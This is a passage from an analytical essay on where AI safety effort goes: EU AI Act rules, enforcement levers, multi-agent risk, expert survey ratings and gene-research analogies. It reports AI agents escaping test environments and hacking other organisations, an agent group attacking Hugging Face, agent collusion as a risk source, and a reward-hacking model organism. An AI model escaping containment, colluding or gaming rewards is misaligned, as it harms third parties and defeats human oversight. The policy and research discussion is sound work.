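To decide which models have high-impact capabilities, the Act starts with a number. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text of the provision, a model presumably has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would need

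6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

and cross the line. With half as much text it would stay below.

The compute count covers only training, so running ten million agents on the smaller model would add nothing to it. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This allows a model's reach to matter to some extent, although each designation applies to one model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the number of companies with such models at 5 to 15 worldwide.

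Under Article 55, these companies must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and give the model adequate cybersecurity.

### What the Code of Practice requires on interaction

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code. The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties into ten commitments. Companies can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act, although doing so isn't conclusive proof. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

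Before releasing a model, a signatory identifies its systemic risks, analyses each one, partly through tests, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them before going ahead and, where necessary, keep the model off the market, restrict it, or "withdraw, or recall the model". These commitments put into practice the deployment lever described in the third premise.

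Every signatory must assess four named risks:

- **Weapons:** help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** help with sophisticated attacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

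Interaction between models is not on this list, but it appears in an appendix on where systemic risks may come from. Samwald and colleagues include "'colluding' with other AI models/systems" and "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems" among the tendencies of a model that could give rise to such risks. Collusion, mis-coordination and conflict are the three failures that Hammond and colleagues described. A separate list of other sources includes "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems".

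How much a company must do about them is less clear. It first lists possible risks, then analyses "relevant characteristics" of each, such as its nature and sources. The appendix calls its entries "potential systemic risk sources", so a company has to consider collusion where it bears on a risk already on its list, but no clause expressly requires a test with more than one model. The closest rule requires tests to match the model's expected use, including its access to tools. A company that sells a product in which several agents share the work would arguably have to test them together, but it would not have to test them against a competitor's agents.

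The Code also treats miscoordination as a tendency of a single model. That doesn't fit cases like the two driving models with incompatible rules, since neither had any tendency to block ambulances.

The rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable also favour what researchers can measure on a single model. For the four named risks, companies must set measurable tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities". For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. So the link between a test result and a withdrawal is clearest for harms that tests of one model can detect.

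The Code of Practice can't make an invalid test valid. It requires "external validity", meaning that a test's results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. A company may support this by documenting how the test environment differs from real conditions. Such a document would help a regulator interpret the sandbox scores of Mythos 5.2, but it wouldn't show how often the model misbehaves elsewhere.

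### The powers since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, gained formal powers on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, request that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Office can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

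The powers also apply to companies based outside the EU, and The Next Web reports that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information. The European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use the formal powers if those prove insufficient.

The first serious test may be close. In early December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January, over incidents that summer in which their agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission had asked both companies in October for details, including whether the breaches had affected anyone in the EU. That month, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was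 investigating. But the Commission said it had only requested information, and in December it was still assessing the replies.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to a second exclusion, in Article 2(8), that puts such models outside the Act's scope. On a broad reading, the AI Office has no authority over what an agent does during a company's internal tests until the model goes on sale. Bloomberg's sources gave the opposing argument that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

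The exclusion's wording helps the Commission. It applies to research on a model before its release, so a company would find it harder to invoke for tests of a model that customers were already using. Both companies also signed the Code, which commits them to assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the law. If the companies win this argument, the EU's powers won't cover research inside companies on unreleased models, where much model-level research takes place.

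The timing was also awkward, because the July hacks came just before the EU gained the power to impose fines. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called this "an uncomfortable coincidence" and complained of Europe's silence.

### The American withdrawal of June 2026

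The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act, but its government has acted far more forcefully on individual models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the technology that companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. An executive order in June had asked companies to cooperate voluntarily and disclaimed any licensing requirement. A Lawfare analysis from October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

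So there are ways to intervene on individual models, and a government can do so even under a law that wasn't written for AI. But the third premise is about applying research findings, and a government with the power to withdraw a model can do so without good evidence. The defence requires these interventions to be based on what safety researchers discover. Anthropic's decision to add the cyber exercise to its pre-release tests is better evidence that this happens than the withdrawal is.

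### Who could act on a finding about many agents

Suppose researchers show that the restaurant assistants from five companies are filling a town's restaurants with reservations that nobody will use. Each developer could retrain its assistant to book only one table. But the first to do so would put its own users at a disadvantage while the other four carried on, so each has a reason to wait. A booking site is in a better position because it could limit each customer to one reservation per evening, which would bind all five assistants at once. The site would need a way to tell which requests came from the same person, but nobody would need to recall a model.

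The site's limit is a platform rule. Agent identifiers, interaction protocols and incident reports are other possible ways to influence groups of agents. The table compares them with the ways to influence individual models.

| Lever | Who controls it | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, delaying or withdrawing a model | Its developer | In regular use |
| Restriction, recall and fines in the EU | AI Office | In force, but no formal case yet against Anthropic or OpenAI |
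| US export controls | Commerce Department | Used against two models in June |
| Agent identifiers | Cloud companies, agent developers, standards bodies | Several products; standards in preparation; patchy compliance |
| Interaction protocols | Companies that write and adopt them | Several in use; no common standard |
| Platform rules | Each website or cloud company | In use, but only within a platform |
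| Incident reporting | Developers, who report to the AI Office | Deadlines for the Code's signatories; little sharing between companies |

Identifiers have made the most progress, according to the 2026 Singapore Consensus by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. An identifier lets a website or another agent check which agent it is dealing with and whom that agent is acting for. Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud offer identity services for agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests cryptographically so that the receiving site can confirm where they came from. China's internet regulator has called for a central register of agents, and the US government started an initiative on agent standards in 2026. But some popular agents ignore even robots.txt, the long-established file in which a website states what automated visitors may do.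 Many agents also exist only for a single short task, which makes a permanent identity impractical.

Protocols are shared rules for exchanging messages. For example, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent lets agents communicate with one another. Whoever maintains a protocol could build in a safeguard, such as a limit on how often agents can pass a task along. The safeguard would apply to every agent that used the protocol, but a company that dislikes it can choose another protocol.

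Platforms can enforce their rules more easily, but only within the platform. Bengio and colleagues describe how Anthropic's service for running groups of agents limits how many can work at once in a session and how far they can delegate tasks to further agents. Tencent Cloud gives each agent its own operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer, so that a failure in one agent's environment can't spread to others on the same machine.

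Incident reporting has the firmest deadlines. Signatories of the Code must send an initial report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each report covers the chain of events and "the model involved in the serious incident". If agents from five companies caused an accident together, each company would describe its own model's part, and the AI Office would have to combine the reports to work out what happened. Bengio and colleagues recommend shared reporting, like the pooling of accident data by competing aircraft manufacturers.

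Some existing authorities can also act on system-level findings. Competition law, for instance, already applies to some sellers who use pricing software to keep prices high. The main weakness is that control is divided. Bengio and colleagues make "multi-agent stability" one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and regard it as among the most recently developed. They ask developers to set rules for delegation, and ask the organisations that use agents to test for failures that appear only when agents interact. They list safety controls for the whole system under "shared responsibilities", and conclude that "no single actor controls the full stack". Companies may also be reluctant to let competitors test against their agents, to protect commercial secrets. In the restaurant case, shared responsibility could easily leave all five companies waiting for one another to act.

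### Are models the right point of control?

Controls may be concentrated on models because they work best there. A regulator can supervise 15 developers much more easily than the millions of businesses that use their models, and a developer can correct a fault in every copy it runs. Control over one company can also cover some multi-agent risks. A large group of OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but OpenAI was responsible for all of them, so a duty on OpenAI can cover the whole group.

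This argument is weaker where agents come from different companies, and weaker still for models that developers publish for download, because nobody can recall every copy. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so restricting a closed model may only help until similar capabilities are freely available.

The alternative explanation is that lawmakers placed controls on individual models because researchers already had ways to measure them. A developer can calculate training compute before release, and capability tests provide measurements for the Code's tiers. No comparable number exists for the danger from a population of agents. If this explanation is right, system-level controls should appear once people invest in them, and the history of identifiers offers some support. Researchers proposed IDs for AI systems in 2024, and within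 two years large cloud companies were selling them. But those companies could adapt existing technology for logging in to websites. Safeguards against cascading failures or collusion have less existing technology to adapt, and remain mostly a subject of research.

Both explanations are probably partly true. The small number of developers is a good reason for regulators to begin with models, and would be even if researchers could measure interactions just as well. But it doesn't justify regulating only models, because the booking site can act on the five assistants in ways that no single developer can. The fourth premise is wrong because there are ways to intervene even where there is little coordination.

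Under the Code, system-level findings can also affect individual models. When signatories list possible risks, they must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel and other bodies that the Office endorses. If the Office circulated evidence that agents from different companies were colluding, every signatory would have to consider it. A company that judged the resulting risk unacceptable would have to reduce it, or restrict or withdraw its model. This wouldn't need a new law, but somebody would have to produce the evidence, and the Code doesn't require any company to test its agents against another company's.

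## Expert ratings of importance and tractability

The fourth premise of the argument for model-level work is that system-level research offers little to experiment on and no agreed measure of progress. If so, experts should rate it as less tractable. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) collected the first such ratings across all of technical safety research. They worked with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and divided the field into 105 areas. Of the 515 researchers they invited, 53 took part.

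The experts rated most multi-agent research as more tractable than both the average area and several well-known kinds of model-level work. But only a few experts rated each area, and the survey left out research on AI's effects on society.

### What the experts rated

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million in additional funding over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements".

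The word "measurable" makes the tractability rating a fair test of part of the fourth premise, because experts who think progress in the area can't be measured shouldn't agree with the statement. The ratings don't test whether anyone can act on the findings. The importance statement assumes that somebody puts the solutions into practice, so an expert could give research on collusion a 5 while doubting that any company would use it.

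O'Brien and colleagues ranked the 76 areas that at least three people had rated on both scales. The table shows all six areas in their "multi-agent interactions" category, one area from a neighbouring category, and some model-level areas for comparison. Where the table gives two rater counts, the first is for importance and the second for tractability.

| Area | Level | Importance | Tractability | Raters | Rank |
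|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | Model | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 | 3 |
| Monitoring of individual agents | Model | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 | 4 |
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | System | 4.43 | 4.14 | 7 | 7 |
| Multi-agent security | System | 4.57 | 4.00 | 7, 6 | 8 |
| Emergent behaviour in multi-agent interactions | System | 4.57 | 3.86 | 7 | 11 |
| Transparency and communication between agents | System | 4.00 | 4.25 | 5, 4 | 16 |
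| Detecting and preventing collusion | System | 4.43 | 3.80 | 7, 5 | 17 |
| Network effects among agents | System | 4.33 | 3.83 | 6 | 18 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Model | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 | 39 |
| Defending against jailbreaks | Model | 3.75 | 3.25 | 4 | 51 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | Model | 3.43 | 3.17 | 7, 6 | 60 |
| Mechanism design and multi-agent communication | System | 2.80 | 3.50 | 5, 4 | 64 |
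| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Model | 3.10 | 2.80 | 10 | 69 |

Feature and circuit analysis is the search for the parts of a model that represent a concept or carry out a step of reasoning. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback trains a model on another model's judgements instead of people's. Research on multi-agent security covers questions such as whether a few malicious agents can destabilise a much larger group.

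Across all 76 ranked areas, importance averages 3.8 and tractability 3.5. The six multi-agent areas average 4.4 and 4.0, so the experts who rated them thought this research more important and more tractable than average. Model-level work is spread over almost the whole ranking, with tests for deception near the top and reinforcement learning from AI feedback near the bottom, so it makes little sense to treat its tractability as uniform.

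The multi-agent category looks better partly because O'Brien and colleagues put some relevant research in a separate category, "Cooperative AI and mechanism design". Mechanism design is the study of rules, such as those of an auction, that lead self-interested participants to a good overall result, so it is plainly relevant to groups of agents. The separate category also contains research on ways for agents to reward one another for cooperating, which scored 3.00 for importance and 3.75 for tractability. Adding these two areas to the other six lowers average importance from 4.4 to 4.0, not far above the average for the whole field, and barely changes average tractability, at 3.9. The people who rated mechanism design were more confident that funding would produce progress than that the progress would prevent much harm, which is roughly the opposite of what the fourth premise predicts.

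O'Brien and colleagues also list the nine areas where importance exceeds tractability by the widest margins. None of them is about interaction between agents. Most concern securing a company's models, for example by hardening the interfaces through which people can reach a model's weights (rated 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability). The list also includes eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows, which is the problem Alice gives up in John Wentworth's story. If researchers are avoiding important problems because they are hard, these ratings suggest that many of the neglected problems concern single models.

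The highest-ranked multi-agent area is building measures of how readily agents cooperate and how well they resist coercion or exploitation. This partly supports the fourth premise, since researchers wouldn't need to build these measures if good ones existed. But the raters expected $10 million to make a noticeable difference, which fits the view that people can make a problem tractable by investing in tools.

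### How much a "promise" score can tell us

O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by a "promise" score, which is average importance multiplied by average tractability. For multi-agent security, seven importance ratings add up to 32 and six tractability ratings to 24:

promise = (32 / 7) × (24 / 6) = 4.57 × 4.00 = 18.29

The highest possible score is 25. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback scores 3.10 × 2.80 = 8.68, so multi-agent security appears about 2.1 times as promising.

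That ratio means very little. The ratings record how strongly people agreed with a statement, and the step from "neutral" to "agree" may not equal the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". If the survey had numbered the five answer options from 0 to 4, the same responses would have produced scores of 10.71 and 3.78, and multi-agent security would have appeared 2.8 times as promising.

The scale also has a low ceiling. Someone who thinks an area could prevent a thousand deaths and someone who thinks it could prevent a billion might both strongly agree that it would significantly reduce severe harm. The scores can therefore miss differences in importance that ought to dominate a funding decision. They are more useful for separating the top of the list from the bottom than for choosing between areas with similar scores.

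The survey also doesn't measure neglectedness, since O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask how much money each area already receives. The effective altruists' formula needs neglectedness because it defines tractability as progress per percentage increase in spending, but O'Brien and colleagues asked about a fixed sum of ten million dollars. That is a large increase for a field with few researchers and a small one for a field that AI companies already fund heavily. A respondent who took this into account would already have given neglected areas credit, so dividing by existing budgets would count neglectedness twice.

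We don't know how many respondents thought about it that way. The word "additional" suggests that reading, but some may have considered only whether the problem was hard. If so, the ranking places crowded areas too high.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback may have a low score, 2.80, because companies already spend so much on it that another $10 million would hardly matter. Multi-agent research may score well partly because so little has been done. That would be a reason to give it the next $10 million, but it wouldn't show that the research is inherently easier. Its high score would still count against the fourth premise, because more money could not produce measurable progress in a field with nothing to measure.

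### Seven raters

Each ranked area received between 3 and 16 ratings on each scale, so one person's answer can move an area several places. For example, if one of the seven people who rated the tractability of multi-agent evaluations had chosen the next lower answer, the area would have dropped from seventh to tenth.

The published variances, which measure how much raters disagreed, allow a rough check on the larger differences. Multi-agent security beats feature and circuit analysis on tractability by 0.83 points. Six people rated each area, with variances of 0.40 and 2.17, so the standard error of the difference is

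√(0.40 / 6 + 2.17 / 6) ≈ 0.65

By the usual rule of thumb, a difference should be about twice its standard error to count as more than chance. This one is only 1.3 times its standard error, and the difference in importance, 1.14 points, is 1.7 times. Most of the uncertainty comes from the raters of feature and circuit analysis, who disagreed more than those of almost any other area. The raters of multi-agent security agreed unusually closely.

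The agreement among the six high scores for multi-agent areas should carry less weight than it seems to. Respondents chose the broad categories that matched their expertise and then rated the areas within them, so much the same seven people probably rated all six. The scores are therefore closer to one small group's opinion than to six independent results.

Those seven may also have been rating their own field. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had first-authored papers typical of each area, and because the survey was anonymous, they could not check whether people favoured their own work. Model-level researchers could have done the same, but ten people who had chosen the category on supervising advanced models gave reinforcement learning from AI feedback only 2.80 for tractability, and the theorists who rated research on why deep learning works scored parts of it even lower.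 For favouritism to explain the result, it would have to be stronger among multi-agent researchers. That is possible in a young field that needs money, but the survey provides no evidence either way.

The report also gives two tractability scores for multi-agent security, 4.14 in its discussion of the results and 4.00 in its tables. The published promise score of 18.29 is consistent only with 4.00, and 4.14 is probably a slip, since it is the score for multi-agent evaluations. The mistake doesn't matter much, but a score of 4.14 would have moved the area from eighth to sixth, which shows how little separates the areas near the top.

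A larger limitation is that O'Brien and colleagues restricted the survey to technical work on a model or its immediate surroundings and deliberately left out governance and social research. Some areas came close to systemic risk, such as methods for preventing AI from concentrating power, but too few people rated that one for it to be ranked. Only 7% of respondents who described their background named public policy or governance as their main expertise. The ratings therefore cover multi-agent risk reasonably well, but not AI's effects on labour markets or political institutions, where the fourth premise is more plausible.

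### The Delphi study of 272 experts

A larger study partly fills that gap, although it covers risks rather than research areas. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons.

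For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy, within five years. The experts did this once for a scenario in which organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, and again for one in which they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". A large fall in harm between the two scenarios might suggest that a risk is tractable.

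The table shows five risks for which Saeri and colleagues report enough data to compare the scenarios. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from rounded figures.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic measures | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% | 58% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% | 44% |
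| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |

"Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result. This risk has the largest proportional fall of the five, though someone who accepts the fourth premise would expect it to be among the hardest to reduce, because no single model causes a race. Power centralisation, which also comes from institutions and markets, has the smallest proportional fall. In these experts' opinion, risks of this kind don't seem to be uniformly resistant to mitigation.

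Saeri and colleagues warn against treating the falls as a measure of tractability. Experts may have thought some risks were easier to reduce, or that work on them was already under way. A risk that starts higher also has more room to fall. Comparing proportional falls helps a little with this last problem but not with the other two. Experts could also imagine different policies because the second scenario was described only briefly, and nobody asked them directly how tractable each risk was.

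Even a perfect measurement of this kind would not show what *research* could achieve. Governments might slow a race by agreeing on rules, without any new research. Or today's pragmatic measures might barely reduce a risk because nobody has done the research that would produce better ones.

The study's experts estimated that, with pragmatic measures, all 24 risks would still have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe and only five would stay above 10%. Multi-agent risk was not among those five, so its estimate was between 5% and 10%. They expected the measures to lower the average severity of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts therefore thought these measures would help with multi-agent risks about as much as with the other risks.

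The absolute probabilities deserve more scepticism than the comparisons. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good general forecasters do. Each expert also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

The experts' written comments show why multi-agent risk is difficult to rate. One expert thought that it makes other risks worse, and that transparency and proper controls on individual systems could deal with much of it. If that expert is right, model-level work is a large part of the remedy. Another expected society to become so dependent on millions of interacting agents that nobody could switch them off to find a fault. No test of a single agent would prevent that. If multi-agent risk does make other risks worse, then some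 of the harm it causes is classified under other headings. For instance, an attack by a large group of agents could count as a multi-agent risk, a dangerous capability or an AI pursuing its own goals.

Saeri and colleagues give a reason for working on models that does not depend on feedback loops. One model can be misused for cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard built into it can reduce several risks at once. But they conclude that safeguards on models can't resolve the structural causes of some risks, such as powerful companies using their position to gain more power. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary, suggests competition policy and labour protections alongside technical solutions.

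The experts clearly thought that systemic risks were important. When all 272 chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. The breakdown of a shared sense of reality tied with dangerous AI capabilities at 21.6%. The IAPS survey excluded most research on risks like these, so there are no comparable ratings of how much research could do about them.

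### Where the effort goes

If researchers and funders agree with the IAPS ratings, the best-rated areas should be attracting new work. *Whose Safety?* found that 72% of peer-reviewed safety papers were about explaining, attacking or training models. The table compares the survey categories that roughly match those three activities with the categories for evaluation and for interaction between agents. Each figure is a simple average of the ranked areas in the category.

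| Survey category | Ranked areas | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations for specific dangers | 3 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Multi-agent interactions | 6 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Science of evaluation | 5 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Interpretability and transparency | 7 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Robustness to attack | 5 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Training and fine-tuning for safety | 7 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Supervising advanced models | 5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
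| Cooperative AI and mechanism design | 3 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Most published papers seem to belong to the four categories that experts rated 3.6 to 3.9 for importance and 3.3 to 3.6 for tractability. The distribution of papers doesn't follow the ratings closely, and tractability alone can't explain it, because the experts rated both evaluation and multi-agent work as more tractable than any of the four.

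This mismatch could arise without anyone having made a mistake. The experts judged what an *additional* $10 million would do, and the categories with the most papers may score lower because researchers have already done the easier work there. But if effort were well balanced, another $10 million should do about as much good in any category, and the ratings suggest it would do more in evaluation and multi-agent research. They support moving some money toward those two areas, but not abandoning interpretability.

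Paper counts are also a poor measure of spending. Companies do a lot of evaluation that never becomes a peer-reviewed paper, including much of the sandbox testing of Claude models, so the count probably understates the effort going into the best-rated category. O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy had awarded $25 million in grants for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks. In early 2025 it also invited proposals for a further $40 million of research in 21 areas, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. So evaluation, which the experts considered promising, was receiving money, although O'Brien and colleagues thought it still received too little.

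Interaction between agents has received much less attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* put the number of full-time researchers at fifty or fewer, but 109 of the 272 experts in the Delphi study claimed expertise in multi-agent risks, so many people know about the subject without making it their main work. O'Brien and colleagues recommend funding multi-agent testbeds within two years and list them among the projects that need less than $10 million. A funding call for research on interacting agents has offered $10 million, the same sum used in their tractability question.

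An earlier IAPS review, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), suggests why companies have not filled the gap themselves. The researchers sorted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Multi-agent safety was one of three approaches on which the companies had published few papers or none, and for which the researchers did not expect the companies' incentives to grow much. This points to the weak incentive for any single company to study collective risks, rather than to low tractability.

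Such expectations can be wrong. Another of the three approaches was the study of "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can examine the fault. Anthropic has since built one, the reward-hacking version of Opus 4.8. The attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI an obvious reason to study how its own agents behave in large groups, but it gave no company a comparable reason to study how its agents behave among a competitor's.

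## Human gene research: what happens when ease of study steers attention

Part of the streetlight reply is the claim that researchers keep choosing problems that are easy to study, even when more important ones are within reach. This is hard to test in AI safety, because the only general measure of a problem's importance is expert opinion. Research on human genes has better data. About 20,000 human genes carry instructions for making proteins. Databases show how many papers deal with each one, and genetic studies give a rough idea of which ones matter for health.

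*I'm looking here because the light is better* (O'Toole, 2013) traces the joke about the drunk back to at least 24 May 1924, when the Boston Herald printed a version in which a man on his hands and knees is looking for a two-dollar bill. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan applied the joke to science in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), where he wrote that "the principle of the drunkard's search" spoiled much work in the behavioural sciences.

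### What predicts the number of papers on a gene

Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, combined 36 sources of data on human genes. They described each gene by 430 physical, chemical and biological features, such as its length and the amount of its protein in cells. They trained a statistical model on 90% of the genes and used it to predict how many papers had been published on each of the others. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. With only the 15 most useful features, it was 0.61. Researchers had already suspected that all 15 made genes easier or harder to study with traditional methods.

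Stoeger and colleagues predicted the attention each gene receives more accurately when they added the number of papers on equivalent genes in other species, which raised the correlation to 0.87. The 16% of genes that scientists had described by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Attention was as unequal in the 2010s as in 2000, although the Human Genome Project had mapped all the genes in the meantime. About 27% of genes had never received the equivalent of one full paper.

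The popular genes are to some extent also the important ones, which makes this less of a problem. The most-studied genes are three to five times more likely to be genes that people can't easily do without, or that genetic surveys have linked to a disease or other trait. But they receive about 13 times as much attention as the least-studied genes.

That gap doesn't prove bias. Under the effective altruists' formula, resources are balanced when they are proportional to importance times tractability. If we treat the three-to-fivefold difference as a difference in importance, the popular genes would need to be 2.6 to 4.3 times as tractable to justify 13 times the attention, which is quite possible.

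Funding gives clearer evidence. A model based on genes' features and their research history in other species predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on each gene, with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 items of information about which genes are involved in which diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and a model using disease information alone reached 0.43. If the NIH had been allocating money by medical relevance, the disease information should have improved the prediction more.

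### Where neglected genes drop out

Researchers may neglect some genes simply because experiments rarely pick them out. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline between genome-wide assays*, checked this with 909 studies that each tested large numbers of genes at once. In such a study, an obscure gene takes no more work to test than a famous one.

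The experiments did find obscure genes. In 148 of the studies, researchers measured gene activity and together found 18,295 genes whose activity changed in at least one experiment. The titles and abstracts of these studies named only 161 of those genes. The 18,295 genes were about as well known as human genes in general, while the 161 were much better known. Limited space explains why the abstracts named so few genes, but not why they favored well-known ones. Richardson and colleagues found the same preference when they picked one gene at random from each title and abstract. Later papers that cited the activity studies named 692 of the genes, again mostly well-known ones.

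Since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have tended to receive more citations than papers on familiar ones, though the choice of gene made no significant difference for large-scale experiments. So while scientists might avoid obscure genes because they expect fewer citations, sticking to familiar genes hasn't earned them more.

Convenience may still play a part. Of the yes-or-no properties that Richardson and colleagues examined, the best predictor of whether authors named a gene was whether a widely used catalogue offered a ready-made piece of DNA for working with it. But laboratories produce such materials for genes they already study, so the catalogue may reflect earlier popularity. The analysis is correlational and can't identify the exact step between experiment and write-up at which authors drop a gene.

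Grants for unconventional work don't seem to have solved the problem. Stoeger and colleagues found that in NIH programmes for exploratory research, which don't require preliminary results, 5% of genes still accounted for half of the publications.

### When a decent option makes a group do worse

The gene data can't show whether knowing about one promising option *causes* people to stop looking for better ones. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a game that 180 people, mostly students, played in groups of five. Each round had five mountains, and each mountain hid a topaz (60% probability), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). Diamonds were worth the most and topazes the least.

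The players took turns choosing a mountain. They could see one another's choices but not the gems. The game then revealed the gems on the chosen mountains, paid everyone, and let them choose again from the same five. Players who picked the same mountain each received its full value. In some rounds, the experimenters revealed one gem at the start.

The table shows the difference in results, in percentage points, from rounds in which nothing was revealed. Earnings are a share of the maximum possible, and the last column covers only rounds that contained a diamond.

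| Gem revealed at the start | Group earnings | Unknown mountains explored | Diamond found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | +44.5 | −81.3 | No clear change |
| Topaz | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Ruby | −3.1 | −38.6 | −56.3 |
| Ruby, if a mountain pays only the first three to choose it | No clear change | −19.9 | −24.5 |
| Ruby, if a mountain pays only the first to choose it | +3.3 | 0 | 0 |

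Showing players the best option helped a lot, and showing them a poor one did no harm. Showing them a ruby did harm, because it was good enough that they stopped looking. This effect weakened when players had to compete for the gems and disappeared when only the first to choose a mountain received anything. The result for three paid players is less certain than the others because it comes from few rounds and is only marginally significant.

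The players who stayed with the ruby weren't being foolish. In some rounds, the three gems were worth 1, 6 and 11, so an unknown mountain was worth on average

0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 11 = 4

A player who explored instead of taking the ruby gave up 2 in the first period for a 20% chance of finding a diamond, which was worth 5 more than the ruby in the second period. The player's average gain from exploring was therefore 1, less than the 2 given up. But all five players could move to the diamond, so the group gained 5 on average and gave up only 2.

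The ruby isn't always harmful. If it were worth 10, exploring would cost the player 5.2 and gain the group only 1, so everyone would be right to stay. If diamonds were common enough, players would explore without encouragement. The streetlight effect occurs between these extremes, when exploring is worthwhile for the group but not for the player.

### Evidence from diseases

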